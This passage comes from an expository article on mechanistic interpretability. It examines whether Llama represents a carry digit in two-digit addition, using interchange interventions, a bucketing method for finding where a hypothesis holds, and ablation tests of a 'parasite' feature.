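If the last token holds only the sum, then no swap there, linear or not, can transfer the carry. For example, 27 + 64 and 30 + 61 both equal 91, but only the first involves a carry. Swapping from either one into 18 + 11 would have the same effect, but under the hypothesized algorithm, the first swap should give 39 and the second 29.

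A nonlinear edit could still turn the circles with periods 20, 50 and 100 back by ten steps. This would change 91 to 81, as removing the carry should. But turning all the circles back by three steps would change 91 to 88 in the same way, so the success of such an edit would show that the model stores the sum on circles, not that it has a carry.

The evidence for this account has limits. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles tenfold for their steering to work, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. They also didn't test for a carry, so one of the clusters could conceivably use something like one to compute its part of the sum.

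### Does the carry algorithm hold for some sums?

A middling score can also mean that the hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a method for finding out which inputs these are. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find the best available alignment for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Swap between pairs of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output. Then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
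4. Train a classifier to predict an input's bucket, and test it on new inputs.

The classifier can use hand-labeled properties or features from a sparse autoencoder. If it predicts the buckets well, the buckets reflect a real difference between inputs rather than an accident of the sample.

The paper's simplest example is a version of GPT-2 trained to compute

$$y=(o_1\wedge o_2)\vee o_3$$

from three true-or-false conditions. The researchers started with a deliberately crude hypothesis that had only one variable, the answer $y$. At one early site, swapping this variable had an IIA of about 78%. In the largest bucket, $o_1\wedge o_2$ was always false, and the answer was therefore the same as $o_3$. So the site tracked $o_3$, and the hypothesis needed another variable for $o_1\wedge o_2$. Repeating the procedure on that variable recovered the whole formula. It also ruled out $(o_1\vee o_3)\wedge(o_2\vee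 o_3)$, which gives the same answer for every input.

The method can also show where a hypothesis about a pretrained model fails. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct was given a list of ten groups, such as people and the drinks they poured, and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the group's position in the list. The bucketing procedure showed that this holds mostly for the first three groups and the last one, and fails for those in the middle.

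The method's third test shows a weakness. The researchers used it on a subspace for the language spoken in a city, and the subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on new data. They found buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98% and concluded that the subspace works mainly within a language. But two English-speaking cities already share a language, so an edit that does nothing would also pass.

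The paper doesn't apply the method to addition, where the same problem would arise. A useless edit would produce two perfect buckets, one with all the sums that have a carry and one with all the rest. A bucket would have to contain both kinds to be informative. If such a bucket covered, say, only sums below 50, Llama might use a carry for small numbers and something else for large ones. Without mixed buckets, the best layer's 65% would probably come mostly from pairs with the same carry.

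### A slightly more flexible map

Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of map as in their gender and verb experiment, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. With this map they could align the carry at the last token, and the results were best at layer 20.

They again examined how the output changed across the plane of these two coordinates. Sums with a carry and sums without one lay at opposite ends of one diagonal, in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

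This is the pattern of a parasite feature, with one direction for reading the carry and another for changing the answer. If the first diagonal were the model's own carry variable, moving a sum from one end of it to the other should change the answer by 10.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by a number $n$ other than 10. In the example, the answer to 27 + 64 would become 88 for $n=3$. No sensible algorithm for addition works this way, but the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every $n$ from 1 to 9. The success with 10 is therefore no evidence that Llama has a carry, since the method would have succeeded without one.

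They also removed the two dimensions from the activation at layer 20 and let the model finish:

| Edit at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the two dimensions found by the map | 98.8% |
| Remove two random dimensions (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The loss is about three sums in a thousand. This is slightly larger than the loss for random dimensions, but far smaller than it would be if the model depended on this plane to get its carries right. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the plane is sufficient to control the answer but not necessary for addition. They caution that language models can compensate for parts that researchers remove, so a small loss is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the plane, but not proof. A second copy of the carry outside the plane could also keep the loss small.

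The removal test also adds less to the first test than it may seem, because removing the plane moves every activation to the same point in it. If that point lies in the region where the answer doesn't change, accuracy has to stay high. The experiment with other values of $n$ gives evidence that is more independent of the first test.

If Feucht and colleagues are right about layer 18, the model has already computed the sum by layer 20. A real carry from an earlier step could still be readable at layer 20 after the model had finished using it, and it would look exactly like the first diagonal. Sutter and colleagues' analysis of the plane shows that Llama doesn't use this direction as a carry at layer 20, but it can't rule out a carry at layer 18.

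The circle with period 20 can't be what makes the swap work for all sums. To change 91 to 81, an edit has to move the sum from step 11 to step 1 on that circle, but to change 41 to 31, it has to make the opposite move, from step 1 to step 11. Yet whenever the source has no carry and the base does, the map pushes the activation the same way. Either Llama must represent the size of the answer in some other way at layer 20, or later layers must respond to the push by subtracting. Neither paper explains which.

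### Which explanations remain?

Linear search most likely finds no carry digit because Llama adds with an algorithm that doesn't use one. At the layer where the sum first appears, Feucht and colleagues found a mechanism that produces correct sums without a carry. This mechanism would make any search for a carry after that layer fail, but they haven't shown that it accounts for all of Llama's addition.

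The carry could also exist only inside layer 18's feedforward block, or be spread over several tokens. It is harder to judge whether the carry is stored in a nonlinear code. Sutter and colleagues point out that finding a parasite doesn't rule out a nonlinear code, and the competition hardly tested for one. But nothing in the evidence so far requires one. At layer 20, a single direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, so the carry is linearly readable there, but there is no sign that the model uses it.

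The block in layer 18 is the best place to look next. One could search its hidden neurons for a subspace that changes the carry when swapped between problems such as 27 + 64 and 30 + 61. Both equal 91, so swapping the sum would leave the answer unchanged, but giving 27 + 64 the other problem's carry of 0 should change its answer to 81. As a control, one could train the same kind of swap to change the answer by 3 instead of 10. If the search succeeded for 10 but not for 3, on digits that it hadn't seen in training, that would be good evidence that Llama computes a carry after all.
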